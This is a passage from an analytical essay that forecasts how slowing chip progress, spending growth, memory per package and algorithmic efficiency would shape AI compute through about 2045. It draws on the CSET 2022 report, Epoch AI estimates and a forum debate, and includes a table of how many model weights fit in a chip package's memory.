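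In the comments, romeo argued that Nesov had overestimated the slowdown, and they settled on total growth of about 1.55x a year as roughly plausible. Nesov combined his 1.4x with 10% annual growth in spending, while romeo combined 1.3x from production with 1.2x from efficiency. At that rate, the second 2,000x would come around 2045. Nesov expected growth to be less smooth, with a painful fall in investment in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower level.

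Total capacity would also keep growing for a while after spending levelled off. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the capacity of one H100), so buyers added about 13 million. If they added the same amount each year and retired nothing, the stock would triple again in three years, even if chips did not improve. The full effect of slower chip progress would appear only once most purchases were replacing old chips.

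### CSET's forecast of 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022) predicted before Nesov that growth in compute would slow. Their report *AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. If that continued, by June 2026 training the largest model would cost more than the US economy produced in a year. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest because of cost, the limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of processors.

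Lohn and Musser calculated that with faster progress in chips, with compute per dollar doubling every two years, the cost would pass US economic output in May 2027, only eleven months later.

The trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months did break, as predicted. That rate is about 11.5x a year, while Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x a year since 2020. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known training run according to Epoch AI. Under the old trend, the largest run would have used about a thousand times as many. The 3.4-month figure may also have overstated growth from the start, since Epoch AI found a doubling time of six months for the deep-learning era.

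But compute still grew much faster than chips improved, and the CSET report underestimated how much companies would spend. Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, on training one model. One data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has since cost about $35 billion, although Anthropic can use it for many models. Compute growth can therefore slow from an unsustainable rate and still outpace chip progress.

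### What one machine can run

Someone with room or power for only one machine can't make up for slower chips by adding more. If that machine has a single package, its speed would differ by the full 4.1x between the constant-rate and slowing paths. The best package of 2036 on the slowing path would be about as fast as the best one from four and a half years earlier on the constant-rate path.

The size of model a chip package can run depends on its memory. The table shows how many weights would fit in one if memory followed each path from Rubin's 288 gigabytes. It assumes 4.5 bits per weight and leaves no room for users' conversations, so practical models would have to be smaller.

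| Package | Memory, gigabytes | Weights that fit, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 2026 | 288 | 0.5 |
| Plateau, 2036 | 990 | 1.8 |
| Linear, 2036 | 1,300 | 2.4 |
| Slowing, 2036 | 1,500 | 2.7 |
| Constant-rate, 2036 | 6,200 | 11 |

Denser DRAM and taller stacks may increase a package's memory capacity only about 3.3x by 2036, slightly below the plateau path. A single package could then run a model of at most about 1.7 trillion weights, even if its arithmetic became many times faster.

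A machine can also consist of many packages. A rack of 72 Rubins can already hold about 37 trillion weights, more than three times as many as a single package would hold in 2036 on the constant-rate path. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* points out that racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs make it easy to serve models of the size best suited to 2024 levels of training compute. The links between chips can therefore matter more than progress in each package for companies that can afford a rack, but owners of robots, cars and desktop computers don't have that option.

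Smaller number formats have also made large models easier to run. In 2021, each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion weights, took up 280 GPUs during training, according to Lohn and Musser. Stored at 4.5 bits each, the same weights would fill about 298 gigabytes, slightly more than one Rubin GPU can hold. This comparison exaggerates the progress, because training a model takes much more memory than running it.

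### Better algorithms

Algorithms determine how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. Lohn and Musser cite a finding that, by 2018, matching the 2012 image-recognition system AlexNet took a twenty-fifth as much computation, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. At that pace, better algorithms would make up for the 4.1x gap between the constant-rate and slowing paths in a little over two and a half years.

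Developers would get these algorithmic improvements on every path, so slower chips would still leave them worse off than faster ones. But a small error in forecasting algorithmic progress can matter more than which path chips follow. If algorithms improved 2x a year instead of 1.7x, developers would gain an extra factor of about 5 over ten years, which is more than the gap between the paths. The rate of improvement varies widely between applications. For language models, Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level, although these falls also reflect cheaper hardware and lower prices.

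Algorithms contributed less than compute during the early deep-learning boom. Lohn and Musser note that algorithms became 25 times as efficient while the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold. If total compute grew only about 1.5x a year, as it does on the slowing path with 1.3x growth in chip numbers, algorithms improving at AlexNet's rate would contribute more than compute.

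Algorithms might not keep improving at that rate, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff. On the slowing path compute would keep growing, so algorithmic progress should slow less than that, but slower chips could still set developers back by more than the 4.1x difference in speed.
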